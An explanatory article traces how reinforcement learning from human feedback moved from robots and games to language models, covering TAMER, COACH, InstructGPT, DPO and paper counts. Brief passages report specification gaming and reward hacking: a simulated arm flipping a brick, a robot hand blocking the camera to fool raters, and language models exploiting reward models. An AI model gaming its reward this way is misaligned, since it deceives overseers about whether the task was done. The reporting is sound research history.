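# How language models changed research on training agents from human feedback

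## Training an agent without a programmed reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. This works well for games such as Go, because the rules determine who has won and a few lines of code can turn that into a reward. Most tasks people want a robot or a software assistant to do have no comparable rule for determining success.

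Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent towards an objective learned from people's judgements of its behaviour, instead of a programmed reward. RLHF became famous through chatbots, above all ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Earlier work applied it to simulated robots and video games, though few researchers used it even there before 2022. The success of chatbots may have led more researchers to use RLHF in those settings, or it may only have drawn work towards systems that write text.

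### A cup and a brick

It is hard to write a programmed reward function, the code that scores an agent's behaviour, even for a request as simple as "set a cup down near you". The example comes from *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), in which DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained characters in a simulated house to follow people's instructions. For a household robot given the same request, the code would have to recognise all the ways people might phrase it, accept all the ways a robot might properly fulfil it, and ignore the colour of the cup. Someone would also have to decide what "near" means, which probably depends on whether the owner is sitting at a table or lying on the floor. The code would have to work from the robot's cameras and sensors, since nothing in a kitchen reports the coordinates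 of a cup.

Programming a reward is difficult even for a much easier task. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm had one fixed task that involved no language, and the simulator supplied the exact position of both bricks. They started with the obvious reward, 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. The arm learned nothing from it, because random movements almost never stack a brick. So they added partial rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table, and further amounts that rose smoothly as the distances shrank.

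Several earlier versions went wrong. One arm learned a grip that made stacking impossible. Another held on to its brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. A third flipped the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the code measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which is in the air when the brick is upside down. A fuller rule would also require the top face to be above the bottom one and the bottom face to line up with the other brick, but it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

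Popov and colleagues eventually trained policies that stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. So experts can program a reward for a narrow task if they are willing to debug it. Programming a reward for the cup is harder because the owner can ask for something slightly different every time.

### The vocabulary

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one stretch of behaviour. In the robot's case, this is everything its cameras recorded and every motor command between the request and the moment the cup touches the table. A segment is a shorter piece of a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *h* steps away by γ to the power *h*, where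 γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

A reward model is a network that learns from people's judgements to predict a score, and it replaces the programmed reward function. It is used mostly because training can take thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can review. The network can score every step after learning from people's judgements of a small sample.

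*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sorts the feedback people can give into about a dozen classes. Five kinds matter most for agents that act.

| Kind of feedback | What the person does with the cup robot | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Steers the robot through the task while it records | The person must be able to do the task through the robot's body |
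| Intervention | Takes the controls when the robot is failing, then hands them back | The person has to watch live |
| Rating | Scores one attempt, or presses "good" or "bad" | Standards shift from one attempt to the next |
| Mark | Flags moments in a recording where the robot made progress or slipped back | Short-term progress is the easiest to see |
| Comparison | Watches two attempts and picks the better one | Each answer carries little information, and the attempts must be comparable |

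Learning from demonstrations, unlike the other approaches, needs no reward. In behavioural cloning, the policy learns to copy the recorded actions. But such a policy has trouble outperforming the person it copies, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate what they would want from a machine. A person may also be unable to give a demonstration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape, which a person may be unable to control but still able to judge.

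### From a choice to a number

Suppose someone has watched two segments and picked one. To train a reward model on that choice, researchers need a formula that links choices to scores, and nearly all of them use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats each segment as having a hidden score. People tend to pick the segment with the higher score, and the wider the gap, the more reliably they do so. In the version that Christiano and colleagues use, a segment's score is its predicted return, the plain sum of the reward model's outputs over its steps:

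$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}, \qquad \hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

Here σ¹ and σ² are the two segments, ≻ means "preferred to", and r̂ is the reward model's output for the observation *o* and action *a* at step *t*. If the predicted returns are 3 and 2, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the first segment, because e³ is about 20.1, e² is about 7.4, and 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) is about 0.73. Returns of 103 and 102 give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

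Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss over all the comparisons collected so far:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu(1)\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

The pair μ records the person's answer as (1, 0) if they chose the first segment, (0, 1) if they chose the second and (½, ½) for a tie. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if they chose the first segment and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they chose the second. Choosing the second also produces a gradient almost three times as large on the two predicted returns, so a surprising answer changes the model more than an expected one.

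The formula implies that people almost never err when the gap is large. But raters misclick and lose concentration whatever the gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This assumption lowers the 73% prediction to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

The reward model learns to predict choices between segments, but a different algorithm then uses it to train a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can produce policies that are worse than they need to be.

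### TAMER and COACH

Researchers were training agents from human feedback well before anyone asked people to compare clips. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. TAMER learns to predict that signal for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. TAMER does not add up future rewards. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered the consequences before pressing the key, so the signal is a judgment of the action itself. In standard terms, TAMER treats feedback as value, an estimate of how well things will go after this action if the agent acts optimally from then on.

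Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines, while the other learning algorithms were clearing five or none. Human training gave the agents a fast start, but some of the other algorithms went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Each task also had a usable score, which Knox and Stone hid from the agent, told the trainers to aim for, and used to measure the results.

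TAMER assumes that a trainer's feedback on an action does not depend on how the agent has behaved recently. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this on online workers and found that they were rating improvement. The workers thought they were training a virtual dog, but its walks were scripted. For two rounds it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group, and in the third round every dog took the same acceptable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers rated the first step of that route +9.8 on average if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been good.

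Reinforcement learning already had a quantity that behaves like this, the advantage:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

*Q* is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the current policy. *V* is the expected return from following the current policy from the same state. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. It shrinks to zero as a good action becomes routine, much as trainers stop praising what they have come to expect. MacGlashan and colleagues built a system on this idea, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which uses the trainer's signal directly in the policy update as an estimate of the advantage. With it they taught a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, five behaviours such as following a ball and shuttling between two objects, each in under two minutes. On the same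 robot, TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. These behaviours had no score, which makes the demonstration closer to the cup example than Tetris was. The demonstration was small, with a single trainer who had co-written the paper and knew how the algorithm worked.

### Seven hundred comparisons

COACH learns only while somebody is giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues argued that this rules it out for problems such as Atari games, where learning a good policy takes thousands of hours of play, and they used a reward model to avoid the limit. Their system runs three processes at the same time. The policy acts and trains on the reward model's scores. A person compares pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that the two cannot be compared. The reward model retrains on all the answers so far, and the policy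 then trains on its new scores. The system trains several reward models and selects pairs on which they disagree to show to the person.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on eight simulated robot tasks, including a hopping leg, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". Each task had a programmed reward, which they hid from the agent. Contractors made 700 comparisons per task, taking three to five seconds on each. For reference, the researchers also trained agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels. These came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher hidden reward. Later researchers call such a program a scripted teacher.

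With 700 labels, agents did nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward also rewards behaviour that usually leads to success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they were clearly better. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which was a useful hint.

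The comparison between human and synthetic labels is rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while each synthetic result is an average of five, and an author did the labelling on two of the eight tasks. The contractors were also told the objective. Their instructions for the cheetah said that it should move to the right as fast as possible, which is close to a description of the reward function. The experiment shows that people can pass a known objective to an agent through comparisons, with little effort and some noise.

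Atari games proved harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games, but they never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Agents trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on synthetic labels, or slightly worse, and often matched agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Enduro, a racing game, they did better than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

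The timing of the labels also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their synthetic labels at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had not been trained on the behaviour that the later policy produced. Labels therefore have to be collected throughout training, which is awkward for a laboratory because people have to stay available the whole time.

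In the paper's last experiments, the agents learned behaviours that had no official score. The researchers themselves compared clips to teach the hopping leg to do backflips (900 comparisons, under an hour), the cheetah to run on one leg (800) and an Enduro car to keep level with traffic (about 1,300). The evidence of success is video. The paper says it is unclear how to write a reward for such behaviour, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, includes a six-line reward function for the backflip, which took two hours to write and produced a clumsier flip. A learned reward is also open to reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In an example from the post, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to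 the raters. They could not judge depth well enough from the video, and adding visual cues for depth fixed the problem.

### Two names for overlapping work

This literature uses two names, which complicates searching it. Two groups independently introduced "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2011, for agents that learn from relative judgements such as comparisons. About a decade later, researchers working on language models introduced "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF). They included the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the new term at first meant the same thing as the old one. Christiano and colleagues used the older term in 2017, but later authors routinely cite their paper as a founding work of RLHF.

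Researchers have since used the two terms in different ways. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the wider category, which includes ratings, corrections and plain-language comments as well as comparisons. Others keep "preference-based" for methods that train a policy directly, with no reward model. The older name survives in control and robotics, while the newer one has moved with the funding to language models. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes early RLHF as work on control problems and recent RLHF as centred on language models. A search for "RLHF" alone will therefore miss some robotics research.

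### What exactly was scarce

In November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, Abramson and colleagues wrote that almost all algorithm development in reinforcement learning had relied on simple programmed reward functions. They said this left the field "generally untested" on tasks where a human must judge the quality of a solution.

A programmed reward seemed sensible because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and hard to connect to an experiment running on a computer. In image recognition, a laboratory can pay for labels once and reuse them for years. Judgements of an agent's behaviour become outdated as the agent improves, because they cover only what it did at the time. Money alone does not seem to explain why human feedback was neglected. Christiano and colleagues had put the cost of 5,000 Atari labels at about $36, at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.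 The need for new judgements and the convenience of automatically scored benchmarks were probably more important.

The 2022 statement is an expert judgement and involved no counting. The same paper mentions a recent surge of work with human feedback in games, robotics and language. "Scarcity" can also mean several different things, and evidence about one of them says little about the others:

- How many papers train agents on human feedback?
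- Do real people give the feedback, or does a program or another model stand in for them?
- Does the agent act over many steps in an environment, or does it produce one answer and stop?
- Does the task really lack a programmed reward, or have the researchers only hidden it?

Kaufmann and colleagues note that many studies test new methods on simulated feedback, so a field could publish hundreds of papers with almost no people giving feedback. It could also employ thousands of raters and have them all read chatbot replies. The early experiments already varied in their trainers and tasks. Tetris had real trainers, many steps and a score, while the TurtleBot had a single trainer and no score.

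Whether a task lacks a reward is the hardest of these questions to settle, because it is a matter of degree. The backflip had no reward function until someone at OpenAI spent two hours writing one. Nobody has a reward function for the cup task, and writing one would take more than two hours.

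## Why the method succeeded first in language models

ChatGPT's training closely followed a process OpenAI had already used for InstructGPT, a family of models that follow written instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described this process in March 2022 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Laboratories have since changed almost every detail, but the process shows which difficulties of training robots and game-playing agents disappear when the agent only has to write text.

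### The InstructGPT process

InstructGPT started from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3 to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text from the internet. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but does not make it follow instructions. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog.

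About 40 contractors supplied the feedback. They wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, most of them also written by contractors, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the responses. This is behavioural cloning applied to text, which language researchers call supervised fine-tuning.

The contractors also ranked outputs. For each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, a contractor put between four and nine responses in order. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, but the score now belonged to a whole response instead of being a sum over steps. For one pair, the loss is

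$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred response and *y_l* the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a gap in scores into a probability. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response turned up in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this.

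Policy optimisation came last and needed no new labels. The fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts and the reward model scored them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, then made high-scoring responses more likely. The full objective was to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

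The first term is the score. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from π_SFT, the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. If the policy makes a response ten times as likely as π_SFT does, the penalty is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. The average of this log ratio over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The last term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary internet text. Without it, PPO made the model worse at several standard language tests.

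InstructGPT's training penalized the policy for moving far from the supervised model, because a reward model is reliable only on responses like the ones it has seen. People had ranked mostly outputs of the supervised models, along with some from later policies. In earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, collecting all the labels at the start left some Pong agents playing endless rallies. InstructGPT could rely mostly on early labels, probably because its starting model was already decent and the penalty kept the policy near responses that people had ranked.

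The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. PPO training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

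The percentages reported for InstructGPT reflect the preferences of a small group of contractors, who agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons and were not the customers who had written the prompts. But a separate group that had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of its own raters.

This recipe is now outdated. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts it with Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, most of them synthetic, and about a million preference pairs. Tülu 3 then added a round of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Leading models in 2026 go through many such rounds, and RLHF is one part of the process.

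### One prompt, one response, one score

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in what they call a "bandit environment", named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler picks a machine, pulls the lever and gets a payout, and the pull has no effect on the choices available next time. In a contextual bandit, the agent also sees some information before it chooses. For InstructGPT, that information is the prompt, the choice is the entire response and the reward is the reward model's score. The episode then ends, and the next prompt is unrelated to the last one.

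Reinforcement learning usually deals with a more general problem, the Markov decision process. The agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, and lands in a new state that depends on both. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) defines a contextual bandit as a Markov decision process that lasts one step, which removes the effect of the action on the next state. The two objectives look like this:

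$$\text{Bandit: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \qquad \text{Agent: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The bandit objective does not contain *P*, the function that describes how the world responds to the agent by giving the probability of each next state.

Before chatbots, machine translation researchers were already treating a whole translated sentence as one action and a user's feedback on it as the reward, according to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025).

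Text can also be treated as a sequence of steps, with each token as an action and the text so far as the state. As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, the agent still has no dynamics to explore, because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. They regard this as the main appeal of the bandit framing. Its drawback is that a single score does not show which part of a response was good. In control tasks, the reward model usually adds up scores for individual steps, so it can learn to give high scores to movements that keep appearing in preferred clips.

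The framing leaves out difficulties that the cup robot from the previous section faces. If the gripper nudges the cup while reaching for it, everything the camera records afterwards changes, and so does the correct next movement. How bad the nudge was depends on whether the robot recovers. The robot also sees only part of the scene, since its own arm may be hiding the cup. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast between preference training of chatbots, which it calls a "degenerate" decision process, and training language models that act through tools.

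### Four conditions that text meets

The bandit framing is one reason RLHF suited language models, and there were also practical reasons. Only some of the practical reasons apply to a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands over many steps.

| Condition | Chatbot | Robot arm | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same starting point can be run twice | Yes, the prompt is just text | Roughly, if somebody puts everything back | Yes, from a saved copy of the files, but the runs then diverge |
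| A person can compare two results in minutes | Usually | Yes for short clips, less so for whole tasks | Often not, if the changes span many files |
| Attempts are cheap and harmless | Yes | No, they take real time and can break things | Mostly, inside an isolated copy of the system |
| Pretraining supplies a competent starting policy | Yes | Partly, since recorded robot behaviour is much scarcer than text | Yes, the internet contains a great deal of code |

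When a language model answers the same prompt twice, the responses are easy to compare because any difference in quality comes from the responses themselves. For an agent, this holds only at the start. *RTPO* (2026) points out that two runs from the same query can be in substantially different situations a few turns later. If one coding agent has found the faulty file by its fifth step and another has not, their final results are weak evidence of which took the better sixth step.

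InstructGPT's contractors worked with texts short enough to compare quickly. Their demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for prompts that contractors had written and 88 for customers' prompts, or very roughly 30 and 65 words. Christiano and colleagues' contractors also judged clips of simulated robots in seconds. However, such a short clip can show whether a robot is running well but rarely whether it has finished a household task.

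Simulated robots meet the first three conditions about as well as chatbots do. A simulator can restore a state exactly, short clips are quick to judge, and a fall does no damage. Yet simulated robots had been available for years without RLHF becoming widespread. Christiano and colleagues' agents had no pretrained policy, so they had to learn even basic movement from scratch. A few hundred comparisons were enough to teach running or a backflip, but could hardly teach an agent to understand a sentence, recognise a cup and work out what "near" means.

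Pretraining was therefore probably the most important of the four conditions. GPT-3 already had most of the abilities InstructGPT needed, and the feedback mainly brought them out. This would explain why PPO took little compute, and why InstructGPT could answer questions about code and follow instructions in French although its feedback data was over 96% English and contained little code.

The drift penalty also depends on having a starting policy worth staying close to. DeepMind's characters in the simulated house had learned one from demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues report that staying close to human behaviour was important there for some things, especially deciding when to speak, but not for everything.

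### Direct Preference Optimization

The bandit framing also made it possible to drop the reinforcement learning algorithm altogether. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as InstructGPT's PPO stage, without the pretraining term: a high reward and a small KL divergence from a reference model π_ref. For any reward function *r*, the policy that best achieves this goal has a known form:

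$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

The formula takes the reference model's probabilities and increases those of responses with high rewards. The normalising term *Z(x)* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Computing it is impractical because the sum covers every possible response to the prompt. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

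$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log *Z(x)* appears in both rewards and cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

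Putting this difference into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a 50% chance, their rewards are 3 and 2, and β is 1. The best policy then gives the first response a 73% chance. Rewards of 103 and 102 would make *Z* enormously larger but lead to the same policy.

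DPO needs no separate reward model, and the language model does not have to write new responses during training. The model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, much as an image classifier learns from labelled pictures. Rafailov and colleagues found that, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, all tasks in which the model writes a single response.

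The normalising term does not cancel when people rate single responses instead of pairs, so the model has to learn it as well, as *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes. Trajectories are harder still, because the term can appear at every step and its value normally depends on the state. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) changes the drift penalty so that the term is the same in every state. But a trajectory of 12 steps still contains more copies of the term than one of 9, so the method also has to adjust for length.

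Chance causes a different problem. If a whole trajectory takes the place of the response, the formula for the best policy favours every trajectory that ends well, including one in which the robot drops the cup and it happens to land upright. But the robot can choose only its movements, not how the cup lands. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids this problem by treating software environments as deterministic, so that the same command in the same state always has the same result. This assumption is reasonable for editing files, but less so for tests that depend on timing or websites that change. Researchers have also adapted the idea behind DPO to robots, but they could not simply reuse the derivation that works for text.

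### Is it reinforcement learning?

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in August 2024 that *RLHF is just barely RL*. He imagines using RLHF to train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which actually learned from winning and losing games. People would look at pairs of board positions and say which they liked better, and a reward model would learn from perhaps 100,000 of these answers. Karpathy calls such a model a "vibe check" because it would reward positions that looked good to people, whether or not they led to wins. The program would also soon find meaningless positions that happened to score highly. Karpathy says that language models do this too, sometimes answering prompts with "The the the the the the", and that developers therefore have to stop RLHF after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

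Karpathy still considers RLHF useful, partly because most people find it easier to pick the best of several poems than to write a good one. His complaint is about the quality of the reward and has little to do with the number of steps. It applies equally to the robot hand that acted over many steps and fooled its raters by moving in front of the camera. It mostly wouldn't apply to a single-step task with a reliable reward, such as a maths problem with a known answer. Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model at scale in an open domain. Training on automatically checked answers has since become routine for maths and code, but jokes and summaries still can't be checked this way.

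The other half of the dispute is about whether one-step problems count as reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a one-step, or bandit, problem is a special case of a Markov decision process, so by that definition RLHF for chatbots still counts. Lambert agrees that it borrows heavily from the field but calls the implementation "very distinct from traditional RL". Whatever the label, success on one-step problems is weak evidence that RLHF can handle actions whose consequences appear much later, the difficulty reinforcement learning was developed to address.

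### Putting the sequence back

Researchers do not have to stop after one response when they train a language model. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on what the model has just written, so the user is part of a changing environment. Only 8.4% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data were chat, so training on single responses matched how customers used the models fairly well. It matched ChatGPT less well, because that product was built around conversation.

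Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, restore the later steps by comparing whole conversations. In their example, a chatbot lacks the information to answer well. Asking the user for details may be best, but a rater who sees only that turn might prefer a direct answer. To judge the question, the rater would need to see the user's reply and how the chatbot used it.

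Their method estimates how each reply affects the final comparison. Leaving out the drift penalty, the value of a reply is

$$Q(x_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,P(x_{H+1} \succ \pi') \mid x_h, y_h\,\big]$$

where *x_h* is the conversation up to turn *h*, *y_h* is the next reply and *x_{H+1}* is the finished conversation. *Q* is the probability that the finished conversation will be preferred to one produced by a rival policy π′. A clarifying question can therefore have a high value even if it looks unhelpful when it is asked.

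The algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), improves a policy by having it compete with itself. Shani and colleagues proved that it converges to a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The proof accounts for the drift penalty and covers the tabular case, in which the algorithm can store a separate value for every state.

They also tested a neural-network version on simulated lessons between a teacher and a student. Training on whole conversations clearly beat training on single turns, and MTPO beat a multi-turn version of ordinary RLHF. In a second task, a simulated car dealer tried to get a high price. MTPO did about as well as reinforcement learning on the actual sale price, although its only feedback was which of two conversations was better. These results support the theory, but they provide little evidence about learning from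 people, because language models generated the lessons, which were judged by written criteria for effective learning rather than by the reactions of real students.

Scoring the whole conversation is not enough if the training conversations come from a policy other than the one being trained. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) reports that models trained with extensions of single-turn RLHF got worse as a dialogue went on. They had learned to continue conversations whose earlier turns came from a different policy, but in use they had to continue their own. The Pong agents failed for much the same reason. The paper's method, REFUEL, trains on conversations that the current policy has produced from the start, and the resulting models held up better in later turns.

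## What counts of papers show about where the research went

Language models were a much easier setting for RLHF than robots, so researchers had good reason to move to them. The 2025 edition of Kaufmann and colleagues' survey also describes recent work as focused on language models. Counts of published papers offer a rough check on that well-informed impression.

Research could have changed in roughly three ways after 2022. Studies that train acting agents on real people's judgements, previously scarce, may have become common. They may have become even rarer as research moved to language models and papers on those multiplied. Or both kinds of research may have grown, with work on language models increasing far more than work on robots and games.

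To tell whether researchers left a topic or other topics grew faster, we need both the number of papers on the topic and its share of all papers. If a topic goes from 50 papers out of 1,000 to 200 out of 10,000, it has four times as many papers, but its share falls from 5% to 2%. Someone who looked only at the share would conclude that researchers had abandoned the topic, although possibly none of them did.

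### Reinforcement learning at five conferences

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) classified 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. The conferences are ACL for language, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning in general. Each topic's share for a year is their count for that topic divided by the number of papers that year.

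| Papers at the five conferences | Earlier year | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All papers | 2,445 (2017) | 19,800 | 8.1 times |
| Reinforcement learning | about 138, or 5.6% (2017) | about 1,202, or 6.1% | 8.7 times |
| Language-model keyword | under 340, or under 4% (2022) | 3,720, or 19% | at least 11 times |

The number of language-model papers jumped to 944 in 2023 and then almost quadrupled in two years. Khanbayov and Kurban call this kind of surge a phase transition and contrast it with reinforcement learning, which grew every year without a sudden jump. Reinforcement-learning papers increased by about 31% a year, but the conferences grew by about 30% a year, so the increase mostly reflects bigger conferences.

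They identified each paper's topics with KeyBERT, a program that converts a text and the phrases in it into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It keeps the phrases whose vectors are most similar to that of the whole text. They ran it on each paper's title and any keywords its authors had supplied, then merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language models" into families of related labels.

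Reinforcement learning has two totals for 2025, depending on which labels are counted. The exact label "reinforcement learning" fits about 595 papers, while the whole family, which adds labels such as "deep", "offline" and "multi-agent" reinforcement learning, has about 1,202. Language models also have a narrow total (about 1,296) and a broad one (3,720). They lead by about two to one on the narrow totals and three to one on the broad ones. Comparing the broad total for language models with the narrow total for reinforcement learning would inflate the lead to about six to one.

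Raw keyword lists can split one topic across several entries. The *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* on Paper Copilot, a website that tracks conference submissions, lists 796 papers under "Reinforcement Learning" and 404 under a separate entry, "reinforcement learning". Together they make up about 6% of the 19,809 submissions. Counting only the capitalised entry would miss a third of the papers in the two entries.

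Neither of Khanbayov and Kurban's totals separates human feedback from other rewards, because the reinforcement learning label describes how an agent learns, not where its reward comes from. An agent that learns Go by winning games gets the same label as a simulated leg that learned backflips from 900 human comparisons. Some of the best-known work on human feedback may not get the label. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues has "reinforcement learning" in its title, but the papers that introduced InstructGPT and DPO do not, and the labeling program would more likely classify them as language model research.

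### What a steady share can hide

Reinforcement learning research grew faster in 2024 and 2025, when interest in language models was at its height. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that work on language models, including RLHF, set off this second wave of research, but they did not test the hypothesis. It is plausible, though human feedback may account for little of the wave. The papers covered by *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) include 8 from 2024 and 109 from 2025, and "reasoning" is one of the two most prominent words in their titles. Reasoning research often uses verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks instead of human judges.

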